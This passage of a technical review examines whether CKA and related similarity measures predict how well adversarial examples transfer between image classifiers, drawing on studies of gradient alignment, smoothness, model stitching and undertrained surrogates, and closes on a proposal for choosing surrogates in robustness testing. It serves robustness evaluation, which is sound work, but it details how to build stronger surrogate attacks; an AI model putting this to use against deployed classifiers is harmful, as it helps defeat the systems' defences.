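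Choosing $Q$ as a rotation produces the opposite mismatch. CKA between the two networks is then exactly 1, and attacks on the input still transfer perfectly, but attacks that add a vector directly to the activations do not. The most damaging vector of a given length for the first network points along $w$. It does $\cos\theta$ times as much damage when added to the second network's activations, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, this factor averages 0, and its absolute value averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.035 for 512 units.

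Gupta and colleagues observed the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Image perturbations made to fool one network fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the activations at an inner layer mostly failed on the other networks, though they had some success at the first layer.

The algebra proves that a low CKA score cannot rule out a good surrogate. It does not show that training produces such extreme stretches, and Kornblith and colleagues kept scale in the index because separately trained networks tend to develop similar large directions. A guarantee requires a measure that ignores $Q$. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves bounds that connect a distance between outputs to such measures, but does not claim that they are right for every purpose. No such bound can hold for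 CKA, because the two networks above have an output distance of zero but can have a CKA score close to 0.1.

### Similar representations, different outputs

CKA can also be high when two networks behave differently, because directions with little variance barely affect it. Suppose a layer has ten directions with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1, and the readout uses only the low-variance direction. Removing that direction makes the network give the same output for every image, yet CKA between the original and altered representations is still above 0.9999.

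Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer's activations one by one, starting with the weakest. At each step they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive. Their standard for a noticeable change was the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

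CKA did not pass that threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. A tester relying on CKA would have treated the damaged representation as no more different from the original than another training run of the same model would be. The probe measures what a newly trained classifier could extract from the layer, so the experiment does not show how much BERT's own outputs would have changed.

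Two other measures passed their thresholds earlier. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that matter in the original activations, did so with about 55% of the components deleted and accuracy at 75%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance did so with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

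$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The tester first centres both matrices and scales each to a Frobenius norm of 1, so $d^2$ runs from 0 to 2. If the widths differ, the tester adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix until they match.

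Procrustes distance has the same invariances as linear CKA but gives weak directions more weight, because each shared pattern counts in proportion to its variance instead of its variance squared. In the earlier example of a layer with one strong pattern and a hundred weak ones, deleting all the weak ones gives a CKA of 0.995 with the original layer, but a squared Procrustes distance $d^2$ of 0.59. However, Procrustes distance can still be large between equivalent networks. In the example with 100 units, $d^2$ approaches 1.8 as the stretch grows, though the outputs never change.

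### What the benchmarks found

A measure that reacts to every deletion is still useless if it also reacts to changes that don't matter. Projection-weighted CCA had this problem. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the random seed affected the measured distance more than large changes in depth did. CKA did better, and could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network.

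Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that rewards both qualities. They collected a set of representations and used the most accurate one as a reference. For every other representation, they calculated its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. With a good measure, the distances and the accuracy differences should have a high rank correlation. The table shows some of their results.

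| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
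| BERT: both training seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer depth | Probe for CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: training seed | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA tracks behaviour well when the representations come from very different depths, but poorly when the models share a design, perform similarly on ordinary data and differ only on unusual inputs. The test in the last row is the closest to a security test. It used the activations of 100 image classifiers on ordinary pictures to predict how well the classifiers cope with altered ones, and neither measure had any real predictive value. The alterations were corruptions such as noise and reduced contrast, not attacks, and the accuracies may have varied too little between models to reveal a relationship. Procrustes was the most consistent measure across the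 whole benchmark, but its advantage over CKA was small.

A larger comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of pictures, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). One of the measures, Jaccard similarity, is a variant of mutual nearest neighbours. It divides the number of neighbours the two neural networks' lists share by the number of different inputs across both lists. If five of the ten neighbours on each list match, mutual nearest neighbours gives 0.5 and Jaccard similarity gives 5/15, or 0.33.

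Two of ReSi's six tests use ten copies of a network that differ only in their random seed. A measure should give lower similarity to pairs whose outputs differ more. The next table shows how each measure's rankings of pairs correlate with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs, for one network and dataset in each field. The sign is set so that higher is better.

| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Vision (ResNet-18) |
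|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Best of all 24 measures | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision, and no measure did well in all three domains. Even the best measure for the image classifier leaves most of the variation in its outputs unexplained.

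CKA was much better at detecting coarse differences between image classifiers. In other tests, the researchers trained groups of networks in different ways and checked whether a measure rated networks as more similar within groups than between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 both for telling ResNet-18s trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones, and for distinguishing networks by how much they relied on an artificial clue added to the pictures. For BERT, CKA scored 0.59 and 0.38 on the same two tests.

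These results give some support to using CKA as a first filter. Candidate surrogates often differ in training data, objective and architecture, and these differences may be large enough for CKA to detect. Choosing among similar candidates is harder. ReSi doesn't show how well CKA predicts differences in output between architectures, because its prediction tests deliberately vary only the seed, and it compares only the last layer before the output.

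### CKA as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer a defence of CKA by showing that it does measure something functional. Imagine a task that assigns a target number to each of the $n$ probe inputs, and collect the targets in a vector $z$. A linear readout of a centred representation $X$ tries to match them while keeping its weights small:

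$$\max_w \;\; \frac1n z^\top Xw - \frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The solution is $w^* = X^\top z/(nb)$, so the readout's output is proportional to $XX^\top z = Kz$. For a second representation, it is proportional to $Lz$. The agreement between the two readouts on this task is the dot product $z^\top KLz$. If the targets are random, uncorrelated and have unit variance, the average of this product over all tasks is $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$, the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing by the size of the outputs gives

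$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\langle Kz, Lz\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert Kz\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\,\lVert Lz\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose the target for the four photographs from earlier, with $s=3$, is 1 for the panda, −1 for the bus and 0 for the other two. The first network's readout gives outputs in proportion to (4, 0, 0, −4). The second network's gives (20, −16, 16, −20), because its strong day-and-night unit dominates. The cosine between these outputs is 0.78, which happens to equal the CKA score. If the target instead separates animals from vehicles, or day from night, the two readouts agree perfectly.

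The derivation explains why CKA reacts so weakly to deleted components. CKA averages over all possible tasks, and a readout penalized for large weights relies mainly on the directions in which the representation varies most. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same derivation gives the mean squared CCA correlation. The old disagreement about invariance is therefore about whether to penalize large weights.

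Averaging over tasks is a weakness when choosing a surrogate, because a panda classifier has one task and most random assignments of numbers to photographs are unrelated to it. Harvey and colleagues also give the best and worst agreement over all tasks of a fixed size, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(KL+LK)$, and suggest that researchers with a particular task $z$ in mind could compute the agreement for that task. A tester could do this with the real class labels. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average. The converse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio, so Procrustes is the stricter measure.

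This applies only to readouts on the probe inputs, so two networks that support identical readouts on 1,000 photographs can still respond differently when someone changes the pixels.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching compares representations by testing whether one network can use the other's. Researchers connect the first layers of a front network to the remaining layers of an end network through a small added layer, and train only that layer. It is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. For Gupta and colleagues' equivalent networks, multiplying by $Q$ or its inverse would make the stitched network match the originals exactly, whatever their CKA score.

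The added layer can learn to copy the end network's activations (direct matching) or to produce the right outputs (task loss matching). Csiszárik and colleagues compared both methods on networks with the same architecture and different random seeds. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20s came close to the original accuracy at most layers. The worst result, from stitching after the first convolutional layer, was 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

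During training with task loss matching, the stitched network's performance improved while CKA between the transformed activations and the end network's own activations fell. In another experiment, the researchers stitched a network to itself and penalised the added layer for a high CKA score. CKA dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitched pairs of independently trained ResNets, with almost no change in accuracy.

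Stitching can make networks seem more similar than they are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Smith and co-workers that networks relying on different clues, such as colour in one and shape in another, can be stitched successfully. This works because both representations separate the classes, which is all the added layer needs. The difference matters to a tester because an attack that changes a clue used by only one network may have no effect on the other.

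### Probes that one network cannot tell apart

Ordinary photographs reveal little about a network's invariances, the changes to an input that it ignores. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) therefore create images to test for them. They start with random noise and adjust it until a reference network's activations nearly match those for a real photograph, such as the panda. They then feed both images to a second network. If it shares the reference network's invariances, it should also represent the two images alike.

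Their score, STIR, applies linear CKA to the second network's activations for 1,000 photographs and the 1,000 matching noise pictures. They tested pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, some trained on ordinary pictures and others trained adversarially, with adversarial examples added to or replacing the ordinary pictures. Each pair has two STIR scores because either network can be the reference. For the worst-case version, they also optimised the noise to make the second network's activations as different as possible from those for the photographs.

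| Training of the two networks | Ordinary CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

Ordinary CKA gives the standard pair a slightly higher score than the adversarially trained pair. With the new probes, the standard pair's score falls to about 0.6, while the other pair's barely changes. Agreement on labels changes in the same way. On the noise pictures, the two standard networks give the same label 52% or 35% of the time, depending on which is the reference, and the adversarially trained networks do so about 90% of the time.

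Nanda and colleagues argue that no measure computed from a fixed set of activations can determine whether networks share invariances, because an invariance is about what happens when the input changes. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show the direction in which invariances are shared. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of a network whose output varies, but the second network doesn't share all the invariances of the first. Transfer attacks also have a direction, from surrogate to target.

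The experiment doesn't measure transfer, because its probes begin as noise and may end up very far from any photograph, while an attacker has to stay within a small perturbation budget. A determined search can also find inputs that separate any of these pairs, so the worst-case scores do little to rank candidates. Ordinary CKA is useful here in one respect, because it correctly rates an adversarially trained network as far more similar to another of its kind (0.937) than to a standard network (0.536). This fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding that defended surrogates do more damage to defended targets than undefended ones do.

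Athanasiadis and colleagues use the same kind of probes to make stitching stricter. They train the added layer to reproduce the end network's response to noise pictures that the front network cannot distinguish from real photographs. When the front network responds to a noise picture as it would to a panda, the layer learns the right translation only if the end network does too. Otherwise, the layer learns to translate the front network's representation of a panda into that of something else, and the stitched network makes mistakes on real pandas.

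One test used a front network trained on pictures in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching into a normal CIFAR-10 classifier suggested high similarity in the deep layers, but with the stricter method, agreement quickly dropped to chance. Stitching between standard and adversarially trained networks also looked much less successful with the stricter method, and pairs of adversarially trained networks came out as the most similar.

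Athanasiadis and colleagues compared both kinds of stitching with CKA, computed once on ordinary test pictures and once on the noise probes. CKA on the noise probes revealed differences that CKA on the test pictures had missed, but its scores could still differ considerably from the results of the stricter stitching. A stitching score is also easier to interpret, because it measures how closely the combined network's outputs match the end network's. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed true value of functional similarity against which to check any of these methods. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

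### Do robust networks all become alike?

If adversarially trained networks share so many invariances, one of them might serve as a surrogate for all the others. Jones and co-workers proposed something close to this in 2022, summing up their findings as "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". They found that robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures had very similar representations according to linear CKA, including on probes made by the same kind of inversion.

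In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the work with more measures and datasets. They compared networks trained to resist perturbations of increasing size, pairing only networks with the same level of robustness. On ImageNet, CKA, Procrustes, nearest-neighbour overlap and a measure based on topology all rose with robustness, so the original result did not depend on CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap correlated significantly with robustness when the probes were ordinary pictures. With inverted pictures as probes, similarity rose with robustness on every dataset.

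On ordinary pictures, however, the more robust the networks were, the less often they agreed on the label. The small differences in their accuracy were not enough to explain this. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to the final classification layer, the exception the survey allowed for. When they retrained the robust networks' final layers, the predictions became more alike.

They also split the ImageNet pictures by whether two networks agreed on them, and measured similarity separately for each group. CKA was higher on the pictures where the networks disagreed, although it should have been lower. The other measures of overall geometry were also higher there, and only nearest-neighbour overlap was slightly lower.

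## What makes adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example transfers when a small change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. Transfer depends mainly on the gradients of the two losses, which CKA does not use.

### The target's loss after a small step

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the picture, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Demontis and colleagues start from a linear approximation, in which a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $\delta\cdot g_t$. The attacker doesn't know $g_t$, and so takes the step that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the budget limits the total length of the perturbation to $\epsilon$, that step is $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s/\lVert g_s\rVert$. The target's loss then rises by

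$$\Delta\ell_t \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\lVert g_t\rVert = 2$ and $\cos\theta = 0.3$, the loss rises by 0.3. A white-box attacker steps along $g_t$ itself, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and the loss rises by 1.0. If $\cos\theta$ were negative, the attack would make the target more confident in the right answer.

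When the budget instead limits the change to each input number, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The gain is $\epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{t,i}$, so agreement in sign matters most for the input numbers to which the target is most sensitive.

A transfer attack with 30% of the white-box gain can have more or less than 30% of the white-box success rate. If the target in the example changes its answer once its loss has risen by 0.2, both attacks succeed. If it takes a rise of 0.5, only the white-box attack does. This helps explain why attacks transfer between networks whose gradients are far from parallel. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cosine of only 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet18 and a VGG16, two image classifiers with different architectures, on CIFAR-10. Attacks from ResNet18s still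 fooled VGG16s 71.4% of the time with a budget of 8/255. A cosine of 0.141 is also well above the typical value of about 0.018 for two random directions among the 3,072 input numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture.

### Gradient size, alignment and complexity

Demontis and colleagues derive two measures from the formula and add a third to cover what the formula leaves out.

The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert g_t\rVert$, limits the damage any small step can do. Strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, tends to shrink this gradient and so makes the target harder to attack. But the gradient's size does not depend on the surrogate, so it cannot help a tester rank surrogates for a given target.

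Gradient alignment is $\cos\theta$, averaged over a set of inputs. In the linear approximation, it equals the share of the white-box gain that the transfer attack achieves. A tester who has both models can compute it quickly, without running an attack.

The third measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss on a given picture changes when the same kind of surrogate is trained on different samples of data. If variability is high, an attack that takes many steps may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate being attacked. Complex models tend to have more variable losses.

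To test these ideas, the researchers trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images each. They used six kinds of classifier, including small neural networks and random forests, with a more complex and a less complex version of each. For every kind of surrogate that they could attack with gradients, attacks crafted on the simpler version transferred better on average. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

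Gradient alignment correlated to a statistically significant degree with the ratio of the target's error under transfer attack to its error under white-box attack. It also correlated with how similar the two attacks' perturbations were. A second experiment, on detecting malicious Android apps, gave similar results. These models were small by current standards, and the largest neural networks had two hidden layers of 200 units.

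### When the gradient changes along the way

The linear formula uses the gradient at the original picture, but the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from that picture. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother network. The error in the linear formula is at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. In the worked example, $\beta = 2$ gives an error of up to 0.25, so the target's loss rises by between 0.05 and 0.55. With $\beta = 0.4$, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.35.

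*TRS* (2021) turns this into bounds on the probability that an attack transfers. For targeted attacks, the lower bound has roughly the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient cosine over all inputs and labels, and $C$ and $k$ are positive. The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s+\xi_t}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

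Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the two networks' average losses on ordinary inputs, $B$ is the greatest length of either network's gradient, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between their gradients. $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's chosen wrong label before the attack. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, because any step must be at least half that angle away from one of them.

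Take invented values of 0.1 for both average losses, 5 for $\ell_{\min}$, 2 for $B$ and 0.5 for $\epsilon$:

| | Perpendicular gradients ($\overline{S}=0$) | Parallel gradients ($\overline{S}=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother networks ($\beta=2$) | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Less smooth networks ($\beta=8$) | 15.5% | 20.0% |

In this example, smoothness affects the bound more than alignment does. Neither bound is very useful for ranking surrogates, because each depends on the most extreme gradient cosine over all inputs, which a single unusual input can determine.

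Perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two networks can have decision boundaries that run very close together, with tiny zigzags that make the gradients perpendicular almost everywhere. An example that crosses one boundary will then usually cross the other. *TRS* reports an experiment on groups of networks that classify handwritten digits together. Groups trained only to have perpendicular gradients were 0% accurate under a strong white-box attack. Training them to also be smooth in a region around each picture raised their accuracy to 93.0%. Part of that gain probably comes from smoothness making each network harder to attack, rather than from reduced transfer between them.

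### Why slightly robust surrogates can transfer better

Making a surrogate smoother can reduce its alignment with the target. Zhang and colleagues studied why light adversarial training, which uses small perturbations, makes a network a better surrogate, while heavy adversarial training makes it a worse one.

Adversarial training smooths the loss. If a training picture is at a local minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\frac12\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the greatest curvature there, so training the network to resist that perturbation penalises curvature. In the experiments, smoothness improved quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. The researchers suggest that alignment falls because adversarial examples move the training data away from ordinary pictures.

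The effect of adversarial training depends on the target. It raised the success rate against MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 59.3% on a ten-category subset of ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, but lowered the rate against DenseNet121 from 70.7% to 65.3% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues also trained surrogates with different kinds of data augmentation and regularisation, and correlated the surrogates' properties with attack success. The last column shows the share of the variation in attack success that alignment and smoothness together explain.

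| Target and dataset | Attack budget | Correlation with gradient alignment | Correlation with smoothness | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 91% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 88% |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet subset | 4/255 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 82% |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet subset | 16/255 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 83% |

Across all eight targets and three budgets, transfer success had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.92 with alignment and 0.41 to 0.77 with smoothness. It had little relation to the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more at larger budgets, as expected if the gradient has more room to change. The surrogates for each dataset shared one architecture and differed in training, so these figures may not hold when architectures differ.

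Some common training methods make surrogates much worse. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels, reduced the attack success rate against VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 71.4% to 15.7% at its strongest setting. Training a surrogate with the same method as the target does not always help, as this table shows for VGG16 targets.

| Training method of the target | Success of an ordinary surrogate | Success of a surrogate trained by the target's method |
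|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 22.5% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Cutout (hides part of each picture) | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and labels) | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |

With Mixup, matching the training method raised the gradient cosine from 0.038 to 0.160, yet transfer success fell. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 networks less smooth, which may explain why the better alignment didn't help.

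These findings limit how far Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer simple, strongly regularised surrogates applies. Heavily adversarially trained networks are very smooth, but adversarial examples made on them transfer poorly to ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by combining a method that improves alignment with one that improves smoothness. Examples made on these surrogates fooled VGG16 on CIFAR-10 96.6% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255. An attacker who can train a surrogate may therefore have a better one than any the tester finds among public models.

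### Robustness among defended surrogates

To test whether adversarial examples transfer better from more robust surrogates, Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a white-box attack and divided the ranking into ten equal bands. They picked one model at random from each band and used it to attack all the other defended models with nine methods. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the method.

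The lack of a consistent relation doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. With only ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate relation. A correlation also assumes a straight-line relation, but Zhang and colleagues found that success rises and then falls. Fenaux and colleagues compared defended models only with one another, so their test doesn't cover the change from no robustness to a little.

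Whether the surrogate and the target are both defended matters far more. The next table shows how much the target's error on CIFAR-10 increased, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attack methods.

| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 |

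One attack method, which continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, was an exception. With the most robust surrogate, it raised the error of undefended targets by 89.5 points. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's defence. If so, a similarity score computed on the downloaded model would measure a different network from the one the attacker uses.

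### Undertrained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020) showed in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* that a second copy of the target, with the same architecture and training but a different random seed, is often not the most effective surrogate. They trained networks of five architectures for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, saved each network regularly during training, and attacked with the saved versions.

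Adversarial examples transferred better between ResNet18s trained the same way on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate came from about epochs 20 to 40 than when it came from later epochs. This held at almost every stage of the target's training. Against fully trained targets, examples from the best intermediate surrogate lowered accuracy much more than examples from the fully trained one. Transfer was measured by the target's remaining accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

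| Target | Undertrained surrogate | Fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.2% | 15.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 26.6% |

An undertrained surrogate can produce stronger attacks than a fully trained one, even if only the fully trained one has the same architecture as the target. On ImageNet, attacks from an undertrained ResNet18 reduced a SENet18's accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 5.6% for attacks from a fully trained SENet18. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch by looking at the results, but nearly the same epoch was best for every target under most attacks, so an attacker could find it by testing attacks on other models.

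Gradient alignment explains only part of this. For every pair of networks, accuracy after the attack was lower when alignment was higher. But alignment often stayed high in later epochs, when attacks had already begun to transfer less well and the loss had become more curved. A regression on alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in accuracy after the attack. MobileNetV2 was the only architecture whose curvature did not dip at intermediate epochs, and undertraining gave it no clear advantage on ImageNet.

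The effect did not appear between networks that adversarial training had made robust. But a tester who tests an ordinary target using only a fully trained copy can underestimate the worst-case risk.

### A bound for sets of surrogates

Attackers often build one adversarial example against several surrogates at once. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat this as a problem of generalisation, with the surrogates as training data and unknown targets as test data. In simplified form, their bound is

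$$R_t \le R_s + \text{sharpness} + \frac{D}{c} + \text{confidence term}$$

where $R_t$ is the example's expected failure rate on targets, $R_s$ its failure rate on the chosen surrogates, and $c$ a constant between 0 and 1. Sharpness is how much $R_s$ can rise if someone nudges the finished example slightly. The confidence term shrinks as the attacker uses more surrogates.

The discrepancy $D$ compares the kind of network the surrogates come from with the kind the targets come from. It is the largest difference between the average failure rates on the two kinds, among examples that work well on surrogates. Two networks' representations can therefore differ without affecting $D$, provided the same attacks work on both. To measure $D$ directly, a tester would have to attack the target, which choosing surrogates by CKA is meant to avoid.

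The bound gives a reason to seek flat regions of the loss and surrogates with varied weaknesses, but it is too loose to give useful numbers for small sets of surrogates. With ten surrogates and CIFAR-10-sized images, the confidence term alone is above 1, the highest possible failure rate.

### Why CKA does not determine gradients

CKA uses a layer's activations $\phi(x_i)$ at the probe inputs. The gradient of the loss also depends on how those activations change when the input does:

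$$g(x) = J(x)^\top r(x)$$

Here $J$ contains the derivative of each unit's activation with respect to each input value, and $r$, which depends on the later layers, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The formula for CKA includes neither $J$ nor $r$.

Two networks can have a CKA of 1 on a set of probe inputs and still respond in opposite ways to a small change in input. Suppose each network takes a single number $x$ and passes it through one unit, whose activation is $x$ in the first network and $x+\sin(\pi x)$ in the second, and that their later layers are identical. At the probe inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sine is zero, so the networks have the same activations and outputs, and CKA is exactly 1. But the slope of the activation is 1 in the first network and $1+\pi\cos(\pi x)$ in the second, which is about 4.14 at inputs 0 and 2 and −2.14 at inputs 1 and 3. Because the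 slopes have opposite signs at inputs 1 and 3, a small step there that raises the first network's loss lowers the second's.

The same construction works for any finite set of distinct probe inputs. For each probe $x_i$, choose a vector $a_i$. Then take a smooth function $h$ that equals $a_i\cdot(x-x_i)$ close to each $x_i$, so that $h$ is zero at every probe but has gradient $a_i$ there. Adding $h(x)\,v$ to the representation, where $v$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, leaves the activations at the probes unchanged. The gradient at $x_i$ becomes

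$$g(x_i) + \left(v\cdot r(x_i)\right)a_i$$

If $v\cdot r(x_i)$ is not zero, choosing a suitable $a_i$ can produce any gradient, including one that points the opposite way. Debiasing CKA or changing its kernel cannot reveal the change, because every version of CKA is computed from the same activations.

Adding probes makes such a mismatch easier to detect, but 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs span at most 999 of the 3,072 independent directions in which an attacker can change an image. The photographs also usually differ from one another by much more than a perturbation budget allows, so they provide little information about how the networks behave in the small region around each one. Adding slightly perturbed copies would supply some of that information, though the much larger differences between photographs would still dominate linear CKA.

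Adversarial examples can also transfer between networks with low CKA, as with the equivalent networks in the previous section. CKA is symmetric, but transfer can be more successful in one direction than the other. The gradient cosine is also symmetric, but the size of the target's gradient and the smoothness of the surrogate can change when the two networks swap roles.

Any link between CKA and transfer must therefore be empirical, and establishing its strength requires measuring both CKA and attack success on the same pairs of networks. The link may exist because networks with similar data, architectures and training tend to develop both similar activations and similar gradients. Zhang and colleagues' results support part of this explanation: surrogates trained on altered data usually had gradients less aligned with an ordinary target's. CKA could then help distinguish candidates that differ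 in these respects, such as defended and undefended models. It is less likely to identify an undertrained surrogate as the more dangerous one, because that surrogate's attacks transfer better partly due to its smoother loss, not because it resembles the target more closely.

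## The proposal to choose surrogates by CKA and the study behind it

Cox and Bunzel published their proposal in November 2025. It depends on an empirical link between CKA and transfer, but they report no experiment of their own. Their evidence for the link comes from a study of 20 image classifiers that appeared in January 2025, with Bunzel as a co-author.

### The argument for mixing similar and dissimilar surrogates

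The proposal addresses a practical problem. Regulations such as the EU AI Act require organisations to show that their systems are robust, and Cox and Bunzel want to give them a figure for the risk from transfer attacks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can test every attack from every surrogate an attacker might use.
2. Attacks transfer when the adversarial subspaces of the surrogate and the target overlap. A network's adversarial subspace is the set of directions in which a small change to an input makes the network get it wrong.
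3. Nobody can map these subspaces in full, but CKA can stand in for their overlap.
4. A tester should therefore attack the target from some surrogates with high CKA to it and some with low CKA, and estimate the risk by regression.

For a target $T$ and candidate surrogates $S$, they define two groups:

$$M_1 = \{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S,T) \ge r_1\}, \qquad M_2 = \{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S,T) \le r_2\}, \qquad 0 < r_2 < r_1 < 1$$

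The tester uses at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. Cox and Bunzel suggest $r_1 \approx 0.55$ and $r_2 \approx 0.35$ for convolutional networks, and advise testers to adjust both values by experiment. They don't specify the regression, so the tester has to decide which variables go into it and whether the result should describe average or worst-case risk.

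Full coverage is indeed infeasible, because an attacker's choice of surrogates is open-ended. They give a weak reason for this when they cite a proof that a problem in defending a simple classifier against poisoned training data is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. The proof has little bearing on transfer attacks, which change the inputs to a finished model rather than the data it learns from. The lack of full coverage mainly makes it harder to find the worst case, because a random sample is enough to estimate average risk.

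### What is known about adversarial subspaces

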